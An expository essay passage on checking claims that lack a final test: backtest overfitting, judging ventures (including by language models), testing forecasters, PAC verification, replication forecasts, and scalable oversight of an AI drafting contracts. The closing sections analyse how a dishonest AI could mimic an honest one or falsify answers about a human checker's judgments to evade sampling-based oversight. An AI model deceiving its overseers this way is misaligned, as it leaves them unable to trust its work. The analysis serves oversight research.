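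The investor's actual goal is to find a rule that will earn money. As with a business plan, the input doesn't settle the answer. The same rule could succeed in one world and fail in another, even if both had identical price histories up to today. No evidence available today can therefore serve as a certificate, and a proof that P equals NP wouldn't change that.

The rule can also stop working because people use it, whereas a valid three-coloring of a network stays valid however many people know about it. Maymin cites research on the New York Stock Exchange in which a predictable relationship between prices disappeared after two economists published it, and a wider study that found such anomalies tend to weaken substantially after publication.

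### How well a worthless strategy can look

Investors treat past results as evidence. A backtest applies a strategy to historical data to see what it would have earned. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) examines what happens when an analyst backtests many strategies and shows an investor only the best one.

Investors usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. A strategy with no merit has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will differ from zero by luck. This error shrinks as the record gets longer, and for an annual ratio measured over y years it is typically about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. A single worthless strategy would therefore reach a ratio of 1 over five years only about once in 80 tries, so an investor might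 reasonably be impressed by that result.

But suppose the analyst tried 45. The slides in which Bailey summarizes the paper give an approximation for the best of N worthless results, measured in units of the typical error:

0.423 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

Z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve's area below it. For N = 45 the two points are 2.01 and 2.40, so the formula gives 0.85 + 1.39 = 2.24. Multiplying by the typical error of 0.45 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.0. Bailey's rule of thumb is therefore to try no more than 45 variations with five years of daily data, and no more than seven with two years. The same formula gives the other figures below.

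| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio over five years | Years of data that would hold the expected best at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 24 |

The formula assumes that the strategies are independent. The returns of variations on one idea tend to rise and fall together, so 45 of them count as fewer than 45 independent tries. On the other hand, a computer can easily test millions of variations.

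An investor who receives the winning backtest can rerun it and confirm every figure. But this correct certificate doesn't show her what she wants to know, because it leaves out the 44 discarded tests. In the cola test, the friend tossed his coins out of the taster's sight. A backtest is more like a tasting in which the taster has already seen the list of cups. The analyst knew the prices before choosing the strategy, so the check included nothing the analyst couldn't predict.

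An investor who knew the number of trials could correct for it. Bailey and colleagues found that analysts and academics rarely report that number, and an outsider can't work it out from the result. They also showed that if past price changes affect later ones, an overfitted strategy will on average lose money on new data rather than break even.

Waiting for new data solves the problem of the hidden trials, but it takes a long time. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, the investor needs 16 years of results before that ratio is twice the typical error, a common minimum for calling a result significant. By then the market may have changed, or the manager may have retired.

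### Judges and business plans

Business plans give a reader more information than a price series does. They describe a product, a team and a market, and an experienced reader might notice things that no formula would catch. The Nigerian government ran a competition that gave winning entrepreneurs US$50,000 each, and researchers later compared the judges' scores with how the businesses turned out.

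McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, found that the scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. The entrepreneurs' gender, age, ability and business sector did have some predictive power. Machine-learning methods could combine many more facts but were not noticeably better than simple models economists built by hand, and none of the methods predicted well.

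A World Bank blog post about the study adds that the researchers analyzed winners and non-winners separately, so the grants could not create or hide a relationship between scores and success. It also reports that a Raven test, in which people complete abstract visual patterns, often predicted success as well by itself as the economists' models or the machine learning did.

The judges scored only people who had submitted a plan. Weaker candidates may have dropped out earlier, and it's harder to rank people who are all fairly good. This could explain why VoxDev's *Do business plan competitions work?* (2018) describes the same competition as a success at identifying entrepreneurs who could put the money to good use. The competition may have attracted and selected capable people without the final scores predicting which of them would do best.

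No other method did much better than the judges on the same applicants, so carelessness is probably not the main reason for the judges' errors. More likely, much of what determines whether a small firm succeeds, such as a new competitor, an illness or a change in the exchange rate, was not in the applicants' files when the judges read them.

Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky found more encouraging evidence when they studied how experts reacted to early-stage ventures in a mentoring program. The experts showed some ability to identify which ventures would reach the market in research-intensive sectors, but not in sectors such as consumer products and software. This may be because a technical venture's prospects depend partly on whether the technology can work, which a specialist can assess in advance, while a consumer product's prospects depend more on taste.

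### Language models that rank ventures

Many recent studies of language models as judges compare the model's opinion with an expert's. For example, a study by Felipe Csaszar and others found a correlation of 52 percent between language models' evaluations of startup pitches and those of venture capitalists. That doesn't show that either is right, since they may share prejudices.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), compared language models' predictions with actual results. The predictions covered 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. Between October 31 and November 2, 2025, while the fundraising was still open, each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in a pair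 would raise more. It judged all 435 pairs twice, once in each order. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes, so no one could discard the failures later.

They gave the same comparisons to 346 managers, three pairs each, and asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects on camera without software. The table shows how well each ranking matched the money raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and random ordering averages 0.

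| Evaluator | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The top row shows the best of about 20 models, picked after the results came in, and this kind of selection also inflates backtest results. The gap between that model and the best investor falls just short of the usual 5 percent significance threshold (p = 0.063). But the models' advantage doesn't depend on that one model, because the average correlation across 19 models was about 0.51, higher than the best human's. In a second sample of 26 projects, the correlations were somewhat lower, but the models that had done best the first time were still among the strongest.

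So a short description contains information about how a venture will do, and a reader can extract some of it with little effort. This supports Aaronson's and Wigderson's intuition, but it falls far short of the guarantee in an interactive proof, for two reasons.

Repeating an interactive proof reduces the chance of error because each run uses fresh random choices, but asking several models about the same project doesn't remove the errors, because the models mostly repeat the same mistakes. Apart from the smallest, which did much worse, the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 produced rankings that correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. None of the larger groups that Csaszar and colleagues assembled did better than the best single model, and combining that model with the best investor lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67.

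Also, nobody in the study was trying to fool the models. The founders wrote their pages to attract backers, and one of the competing models, a version of GPT-5, turned those pages into uniform summaries. If founders knew that a particular model decided who got funded, they could test many drafts against it and submit the one it rated highest, much as an analyst can keep adjusting a strategy until it does well in a backtest. A 79 percent record on ordinary projects is weak evidence of how the model would handle drafts chosen this way.

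The study also shows that people can disagree about who judged well even after the results are known. The five projects the managers ranked highest raised 85 percent as much as the five that actually raised the most. The five that the best investor ranked highest raised only 50 percent as much, although that investor's overall ranking was more accurate. Money on Kickstarter is very unevenly distributed: one of the 30 projects raised $481,926, more than a third of the total, and another raised $10. An evaluator who spots the few big successes can therefore do well by total money raised while ranking the rest poorly. Whether that counts as good judgment depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

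### Problems without a final test

Csaszar and colleagues could score the predictions because they chose one number, the money raised, and one date, the close of fundraising. This is similar to comparing a warhead with a template. Their measure leaves out whether the founders delivered the product or made a profit, and they call fundraising an incomplete proxy for a venture's performance.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 paper *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* calls public policy problems such as poverty, crime and highway routing "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics or chess. A wicked problem has no agreed formulation, because people who see its causes differently will describe different problems. It is never definitively solved, so planners stop when time or money runs out. There is also no immediate or final test of a plan, because its consequences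 spread for years and later ones may outweigh the early benefits. Nor can planners learn by trial and error, because a city that has built a highway can't go back and see what would have happened without it.

Strategy scholars often put business decisions in the same class, and much of the argument carries over. A price cut may raise sales this year, start a price war next year and drive a rival out of business the year after, so whether it looks like a success depends on when it is judged. The argument is strongest for large, unique decisions, such as a merger, and much weaker for a lender that makes thousands of small loans, because the lender can define what counts as a default and learn from the record.

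Parts of a strategy can still be checked. Suppose a café's owner expects 250 customers a day, 300 days a year, each spending $9 on food that costs $3 to make. Rent, wages and other fixed costs come to $378,000 a year. Each daily customer is worth $6 × 300 = $1,800 a year, so the café breaks even at 210 customers a day, and with 250 it makes a profit of $72,000 a year. A reader can confirm this arithmetic in a minute. She can also look up whether the lease permits cooking and whether the quoted rent is right. If the owner forgot to include wages, the reader will find out before anyone signs anything.

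These checks turn the plan into a conditional claim that the café will make money if at least 210 people come each day. The condition is still informal, but it is much narrower than the original question, and the reader can look for evidence about it, for example by counting customers at a similar café nearby. Such steps may well make up most of the work of reviewing a plan.

As with security holes in software, these checks are better at showing that a plan is bad than that it is good. A plan that passes them all may still fail for lack of customers. Someone selling a bad plan can get the arithmetic, permits and quoted rent right and lie only in the forecast of 250 customers.

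## Testing whether a forecaster knows anything

Csaszar and colleagues could wait for the fundraising to close and see which predictions had come true. It is harder to check a forecaster who states probabilities. If she gives rain a 70 percent chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been right, because she expected three such days in ten to be dry. Scientists also express judgments this way, for example by giving a colleague's experiment a 40 percent chance of working a second time. One outcome is almost no evidence of whether such a forecast was good, but the outcomes of many forecasts might show whether the forecaster knows anything.

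A test of a forecaster is a rule that takes her forecasts and the outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail". The test is complete if someone who knows the true probabilities will very probably pass. It would be sound if someone who knows nothing would very probably fail.

### Calibration

The best-known test checks calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The table compares three forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of which were rainy.

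| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 20 days, of which 18 were wet; 15% on 80 days, of which 12 were wet | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cora | 90% before every wet day, 10% before every dry day | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Ann knows only the base rate (the overall share of wet days), yet she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful to anyone planning a picnic. Cora would fail a strict calibration test, because it rained every time she gave a 90 percent chance of rain and never when she gave a 10 percent chance. Her forecasts are still more useful than Ann's. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) use similar examples to suggest that calibration is a weak criterion and easy to meet.

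The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0. Lower scores are better, and the Brier score ranks the three sensibly. But testers can't use it to set a pass mark. If every day had an independent 30 percent chance of rain, Ann's 0.21 would be the best score anyone could expect. A tester who doesn't know how predictable the weather is can't tell whether 0.21 reflects ignorance or perfect knowledge. Foster and Vohra therefore recommend such scores for comparing two forecasters, not for testing one.

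### Passing without knowing anything

Ann at least had to know the base rate. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a strategic forecaster doesn't need even that to pass a very simple test, which only compares the average forecast with the share of wet days. He says 50 percent on the first day. After that he says 100 percent whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0 percent whenever they add up to more. If the first day is wet, his total is half a day too low, so he says 100 percent. Another wet day leaves it half a day too low, and a dry one makes it half a day too high. The gap is never more than half a day, so after 1,000 days his average forecast is within 0.05 percentage points of the share of wet days, whatever the weather.

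A calibration test would catch him, since many of his 100 percent days would be dry. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test in any weather if he uses a random device to choose his forecasts. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear. The forecaster needs the randomness because someone who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points.

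Foster and Vohra report that a tester still can't tell whether a forecaster knows anything, even by checking calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, and so on. For any countable list of such subdivisions, which could include every one that a computer program can define, some forecasting method is calibrated on all of them in the long run.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general theorem in 2003 about tests that decide after a fixed number of days. If such a test passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least 99 percent of the time, whatever those probabilities are, then some randomized forecasting method that requires no knowledge of the weather also passes at least 99 percent of the time on every possible sequence of weather. So a test that is complete in every possible world has no soundness against someone who knows how the test works.

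### The minimax argument

The proof treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary rainmaker, who chooses each day's weather by any rule, including a random one. The forecaster wins if he passes the test.

1. Suppose the rainmaker has to reveal his rule first, though not how his dice will fall. From the rule and the weather so far, the forecaster can work out the true probability of rain each day and announce it.
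2. The test passes anyone who announces the true probabilities at least 99 percent of the time. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every rule, including every random mixture of rules, because a mixture is just another rule with its own probabilities.
3. Now suppose the forecaster has to choose his method without knowing the rule. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, each has finitely many strategies, and both may choose at random. It shows that a player with a good reply to every randomized strategy of his opponent also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them.
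4. So one randomized method passes at least 99 percent of the time against every rainmaker, and the forecaster can use it without knowing which one he faces.

The third step is surprising because having a good response to each strategy doesn't normally mean that a single response is good against all of them. Matching pennies shows how randomness can provide one. Each player shows a coin, and the first player wins if the two match. If he knows that his opponent shows heads 70 percent of the time, he can show heads and win 70 percent of the time. If he knows nothing about his opponent, he can toss his coin and win half the time against anybody. If his opponent also tosses a coin, he can't do better than half even if he knows that.

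Hart's version of the proof shows how long this takes for calibration. If the forecaster uses N evenly spaced values, N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. With N = 10, he uses 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95. If he knew the rainmaker's rule, rounding would put him off by at most 5 points. Over 1,000 days he would use each value about 100 times if he used them equally, and chance typically shifts the frequency of rain over 100 days by up to 5 points, for a total error of up to 10. The minimax theorem then gives a forecaster who doesn't know the rule the same guarantee. To bring the error down to 5 points, 8,000 days are enough, or about 22 years. The proof shows only that a suitable method exists, but other researchers have constructed specific methods.

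The theorem assumes that the tester rules out no pattern of weather in advance and judges one forecaster by himself, using only the forecasts he made along the way. It also assumes that the forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computing power. Keeping the test secret doesn't help if he knows which tests she might use and how likely each is. He then faces a random mixture of them, and a mixture of tests that pass the true probabilities also passes them, so the theorem still applies. More data doesn't help either, because Olszewski and Sandroni proved a version for tests that can go on forever, provided the tester never uses predictions about events that haven't happened.

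A secret random choice worked very well for the warhead inspector because she knew in advance what readings a matching item should give. A forecast tester has no such standard, because she has to accept the true probabilities, whatever they are, and any weather is likely under some theory.

In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) consider a client who pays an expert for a theory and fines him if the theory fails her test. Suppose the fee is $10,000, the fine is $100,000, and the test wrongly fails the truth 1 percent of the time. A charlatan can also keep his risk of failing to 1 percent, so he can expect to earn at least $9,000. A fine above $1 million might deter him, but it could also deter a true expert, who may face the same risk. The charlatan can keep passing even if his forecasts are far from the true probabilities, and a client who relies on them can lose a lot.

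### What a tester can assume instead

A tester can get around the theorem by accepting only some theories. Suppose she knows that the outcomes behave like tosses of a single biased coin, and asks the forecaster to name the bias. After 10,000 tosses she passes him if the share of heads is within 2 points of his number. A true expert almost always passes, because luck typically moves the share by half a point at most. Someone who names a number at random passes no more than about 4 percent of the time. The minimax argument fails at its second step because a rainmaker who picks the coin at random follows a rule that doesn't match any single coin, so the forecaster isn't allowed to announce it.

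*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for a wider class of theories, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Foster and Vohra describe another test, by Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, in which the forecaster has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about future frequencies.

This approach requires assuming that the world belongs to the chosen class. Olszewski and Sandroni object that this is very difficult to show for something like inflation or national income. They add that a tester who knew that the process came from a simple family could estimate it from the data without the expert. In the coin example, she will know the bias quite accurately after 10,000 tosses, so the expert can only tell her sooner.

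She could instead ask for the forecaster's whole theory before any data arrive, with a probability of rain after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test of such theories that always passes the true theory and that no randomized strategy can be sure of passing. The test uses the theory's predictions about weather that never occurred. But a complete theory of only 30 days contains more than a billion probabilities, so an expert could supply one only as a formula. Some versions of the test can reject a theory after finitely many days, but Foster and Vohra warn that catching an ignorant forecaster may take an extremely long time.

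#### Comparing two forecasters

Ann passes when the tester looks at her alone, but not when the tester sorts the same 100 days by what both she and Ben said. On the 20 days when Ben said 90 percent, Ann said 30 percent, and it rained on 18. On the other 80 days she also said 30 percent, and it rained on only 15 percent of them. Ben is still calibrated, because Ann's constant forecast doesn't divide his days any further. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed this test, called cross-calibration, in 2008. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), they proved that someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. If such an expert takes part, the set of worlds in which a charlatan has any chance of passing is small in a topological sense, which doesn't mean it is improbable.

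Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, also in 2008, compared how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster always says 50 percent, while another gives 80 percent to one outcome each day and is right on 16 days out of 20. The ratio of her probability to his is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each time she is right and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 each time she is wrong. After 20 days it is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1. If the true probability had been 50 percent every day, her chance of ever getting that far ahead would have been at most 1 in 47. A charlatan is therefore unlikely to beat an informed rival by much. He can avoid falling behind only by making nearly the same forecasts, in which case it makes little difference which of them the tester picks.

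These tests assume that at least one forecaster is informed, much as interactive proofs with two competing provers require one prover to argue for the truth. Foster and Vohra report that if no forecaster is informed, all of them can produce false forecasts that pass. The tests also assume that an uninformed forecaster doesn't know his rival's method in advance, because the rival's forecasts would then be part of a test he already knows.

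#### Limiting the forecaster's computing power

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) considers charlatans with limited computing power. It describes a fast test that a forecaster without knowledge can fool only by solving problems that researchers believe are infeasible. An earlier version (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) gives the details. The tester treats the string of wet and dry days as code for a number followed by its prime factors, such as 8,633 and then 89 and 97. If the factors are correct, which she can check quickly, she fails any forecaster who gave them less than, say, a 1 percent chance once the number had appeared. If the string is anything else, she passes everyone.

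Someone who knows the rainmaker's rule fails less than 1 percent of the time. A charlatan has to find the factors himself, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for suitable numbers with many hundreds of digits. In the 2006 paper, the string can also encode a conversation between a prover and a verifier about a problem in PSPACE. A charlatan who could always pass that test could play the prover.

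Fortnow and Vohra seem to go too far in concluding that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. They show that no charlatan with ordinary computers can fool every good test, but their tests catch him only when the outcomes contain answers to hard computational problems, such as factoring. As far as anyone knows, neither the weather nor the results of psychology experiments contain such answers. Their theorem also leaves calibration as easy to fake as before.

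### Checking a rule learned from data

Sometimes an expert offers a general rule instead of a series of forecasts. Suppose a company sells a hospital a rule that flags patients as ill, and claims that it is nearly as accurate as any rule of its kind. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked when a buyer can check such a claim with less data than it takes to find the rule. They called this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner has to find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in a given class. The theory assumes that every case is an independent draw from the same unchanging source, and that the buyer can collect her own cases and learn the true answer for each. The general theorem about forecasters does not restrict the world in this way.

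Checking the rule's error rate takes little data. About 4,600 random patients are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however complicated the rule is. But the company also claims that no other rule in the class does much better, which resembles the claim that a network has no valid three-coloring. The data needed to learn a good rule grow in proportion to d/ε², where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

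For some classes, the company can supply short evidence that no rule in the class does much better. Suppose every patient has a score, and the class contains all rules of the form "ill if the score is at least t". The company reports that 5 percent of all patients are ill with scores below 40, and another 5 percent are healthy with scores of 40 or more. A cutoff of 40 or higher misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff wrongly flags everyone in the second, so every cutoff gets at least 5 percent of patients wrong. A cutoff of 40 gets 10 percent wrong, which is at most twice the lowest error rate in the class. To check this, the hospital only has to estimate the two percentages from its own patients.

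With one cutoff, checking saves few samples, because learning the cutoff takes few too. It can save more in richer classes, such as rules with a separate cutoff for each of many groups. Goldwasser and her colleagues found a class for which checking needs far fewer samples than learning, and another for which it needs about as many, apart from a logarithmic factor. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer later proved that checking always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. For d = 10,000, checking can therefore reduce the number of samples by a factor of at most about 100.

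*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a protocol that works for a general class of rules, but the verifier has to draw as many samples as a learner would. She sends them to the prover, who returns a rule and claims that it is nearly the best in the class on those samples. An interactive proof then confirms this claim, which is an exact statement about a finite list of cases. This can spare her a very long search for the rule, but the sample still has to be large enough that no rule in the class is likely to look much better on it than it really is, as investment strategies can in backtests.

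### Predicting which studies replicate

Replications give scientists a fairly direct way to score one another's judgment. A team repeats a published study with new data, and by the usual criterion the study replicates if the effect is again statistically significant at the 5 percent level and in the same direction. Some researchers trade on the result beforehand in a prediction market, where a contract pays a fixed amount if the study replicates and its price serves as the forecast. Under a common pricing rule, a trader who moves the price from 50 to 80 cents on the dollar gains in proportion to log(0.8/0.5) if the study replicates and loses in proportion to log(0.5/0.2) if it doesn't. These are the ratios we used to compare two forecasters, so the market pays traders for forecasting better than whoever traded before them.

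Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, compared such markets with a simple statistical model on 70 studies. The model used only the pattern of results in each study's field and the study's p-value, which is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

| Field | Markets' Brier score | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
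| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| All, weighted | 0.220 | 0.216 |

Saying 50 percent every time scores exactly 0.25, so both methods predict only slightly better than that. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because chance also affects whether a replication succeeds. Vu and Faridani estimate that repeating a study that had a p-value of exactly 0.05, with the same sample size, would give a significant result again only 10 to 25 percent of the time.

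The largest recent effort is SCORE, a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Zimmer (2026) in *The New York Times*, a DARPA official wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict how trustworthy a study is. The project started in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports success rates of 76 and 78 percent for two ways of collecting human predictions, each measured by its most favorable metric. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective.

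*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that produced an unhelpful automated forecast. Software traders trained on 402 earlier replications bet on whether 30 SCORE claims would replicate, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and its authors' records. Their final prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted success every time and were right on 17 of the 30. This is close to what Ann does with the weather. When researchers traded alongside the software, the final prices were right on 16.

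Chakravorti and colleagues nevertheless report that the mixed markets matched or beat the software in most fields. Averaged over the six fields, the mean distance between the price and the outcome was 0.454 for the mixed markets and 0.470 for the software alone. But this measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who declared all 30 claims certain to replicate would have scored 0.433, better than either.

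These markets ran in 2023, and newer systems may do better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues whose title states that large language models can predict the results of social science experiments. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute post which concludes that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Predicting an experiment's result overlaps with judging whether a published finding will hold up, but they are different tasks.

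Even the outcome of a replication can be uncertain. The SCORE teams tried to replicate 274 findings from 164 papers, and *Should We Trust Social Science Research?* (Stewart-Williams) summarizes the headline result as about 55 percent holding up. But the project's own paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), applied 13 measures of success and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested these measures in simulations and found that, at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite verdict. A forecaster who gave every claim a 50 percent chance would be almost perfectly calibrated by the median measure, but more than 20 points off by the strictest or the most lenient.

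## A long contract checked with few human judgments

A replication produces a number, but the only test of a legal contract on the day it is signed is whether a competent lawyer would approve it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses contracts as its example of a task that depends on human judgment. An AI system drafts long contracts, and its developers want to grade each draft and train the system on the grades. Having a lawyer read every page of every draft would cost far too much, so the developers would like the AI to do most of the work of showing that a draft is sound, while the lawyer answers only a few questions.

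Suppose a draft has 1,000 clauses and counts as correct if the lawyer would approve every one. A simple program could check the draft by asking her about each clause and counting the approvals. The counting is formal, so only her answers are informal. Theorists therefore model her as an oracle, meaning a source of answers that the program can query even though nobody has a formula for producing them.

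### Asking the lawyer about a clause that doesn't exist

The sum-check protocol seems suited to this task because it confirms a total over many cases by evaluating a formula once. Ten binary digits give 1,024 labels, enough for every clause. Let g be 1 if the lawyer objects to the clause with a given label and 0 otherwise, with the 24 spare labels set to 0. The AI claims that the total of g is 0. Ten rounds of questions would reduce this claim to a single value of g.

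But the verifier has to draw its test point at random from a large range, so the ten "digits" might begin 57, 3, 88. No clause has that label, so the lawyer has nothing to judge. As with the closed box in the sum-check example, the verifier could work out the value at that point only by asking her about every clause.

Complexity theorists have a precise version of this failure. A random oracle is a function whose answer to each possible question is chosen by coin tosses and then fixed. If the prover and the verifier both have access to the same random oracle, then with probability one IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE. Fortnow and Sipser constructed their oracle specially, but almost any oracle would have worked.

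The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, draws a rule of thumb from this, the relativisation heuristic: a theorem about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because the verifiers are people, and people look like oracles from outside. The heuristic has several caveats. It doesn't define exactly what it means for a result to fail to relativize. Someone may find a useful exception, which would be welcome, because the methods that fail to relativize are often the stronger ones. The heuristic applies to messy settings where a human does the checking, not to those where a stronger verifier is available. And a theorem that relativizes may still be useless, because an oracle can represent the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

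A lawyer's judgments are more regular than a random oracle's. She follows statutes and precedents, and if she rejects one clause she will probably reject a similar one. The random oracle is a deliberately pessimistic substitute for her. Any method that works for every oracle will also work for her. If a method fails for a random oracle, it might still work for her, but whoever proposes it has to say what regularity in her judgments it relies on.

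### Why questioning the AI doesn't help

Suppose the verifier may question the AI without limit but may ask the lawyer about only n clauses. In one situation, the lawyer would approve all 1,000 clauses, and an honest AI convinces the verifier. In another, she would approve every clause except clause 417, and a dishonest AI sends exactly the messages the honest AI would send in the first situation. The verifier can't tell the two situations apart unless it happens to ask her about clause 417.

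If the verifier asks humans about n of the contract's 1,000 clauses, at least one clause has a probability of n/1,000 or less of being checked. A verifier that always accepts sound contracts will miss a flaw in that clause whenever it doesn't ask about it. To catch a single bad clause 95 percent of the time, it must therefore ask about at least 950 clauses. A plain random sample of 950 clauses does equally well, so questioning the AI doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed. A rival AI that named the bad clause could reduce it, which is part of the appeal of debate.

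Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a much more general theorem in 2025. As Chen and colleagues describe it, no interactive proof can save work on every computation that consults an oracle, because some results depend on every oracle answer being right. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds that the theorem holds for random oracles and still applies if the verifier guards only against provers with feasible computing power.

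The hard case can be pictured as an enormous table. Each row stands for a molecule and each column for a laboratory test, and an entry is 0 if the molecule passes. With m tests there are 2ᵐ molecules, and every entry is an independent coin toss. The AI claims that some molecule passes every test. Someone who knows which molecule it is can confirm this with m tests. A dishonest AI can pick any molecule and pretend it passes every test, and the verifier will notice only if it tests that same molecule. The verifier therefore needs the molecule's full description, which is m bits long, so the conversation can't be much shorter than the list of tests.

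### How many clauses to sample

A long contract is much easier to check with few human judgments if a few bad clauses don't matter. The table shows how many clauses the verifier must ask the lawyer about to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

| Bad clauses among 1,000 | Checks, never repeating a clause | Checks, drawing afresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 2,995 |
| 2 | 777 | 1,497 |
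| 10 | 258 | 299 |
| 50 | 57 | 59 |
| 500 | 5 | 5 |

If 50 of a contract's 1,000 clauses are bad, each random draw misses them 95 percent of the time, so the chance that 59 draws all miss them is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad clauses and hardly at all on the length of the contract. If 5 percent of a million clauses were bad, 59 checks would still be enough.

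The verifier's job is easy or nearly impossible depending on how many bad clauses it takes to ruin the contract. For a client about to sign, one is usually enough. A liability clause with no upper limit, or a payment of $10 million where the parties meant $1 million, can cost more than the other 999 clauses are worth. The developers training the AI may mind a single bad clause less. They want to know whether its drafts are improving, and a check that catches 50 bad clauses but misses one could be good enough for that.

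Other kinds of work also differ in how much damage a single error can do. The main cable of a suspension bridge can lose a few of its thousands of wires, but a crane drops its load if its only hook breaks. An estimate that adds up 1,000 costs of similar size will be about right even if ten of them are wrong, but an estimate in which one item makes up half the total won't be if that item is wrong. Sampling is especially unsuitable for a security plan, because an attacker will look for the one weakness that the sample missed. A scientific conclusion based on the average of many measurements is much less vulnerable to a single error than one that needs twenty inferences in a row to be right.

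A lawyer could combine the two approaches. If she reads all 100 clauses on liability, payment and termination and samples 57 of the other 900, she makes 157 judgments instead of 1,000 and probably catches most serious problems. But she has to know where serious problems can occur, and a drafter who wanted to mislead her could put one in the definitions.

Sampling is also unreliable when a contract has only a few bad clauses. If there are ten, 57 checks will find at least one a little under half the time, so whether the contract is accepted is largely luck. The method suits someone who wants to accept flawless contracts and reject those with 50 or more bad clauses, and who doesn't care what happens in between.

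### Repeating the questions

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, no matter which ones. They think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or taking the majority view of several people. They leave a theoretical model of this intuition as an open problem.

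Asking several lawyers about each clause and taking the majority view protects against random mistakes. If each lawyer independently misjudges 5 percent of clauses, a majority of three misjudges fewer than 1 percent. But repetition doesn't help much against an AI that lies about what the lawyers would say. For a contract with 1,000 clauses, three lawyers would give 3,000 answers, and the AI can change the verdict on a clause by falsifying two answers about it. With 101 lawyers there are 101,000 answers, and 51 false ones about the same clause are enough. The share the AI has to falsify is 1 in 1,500 with three lawyers and falls toward 1 in 2,000 as the panel grows. To detect so few false answers, a random sample would need more questions than the contract has clauses.

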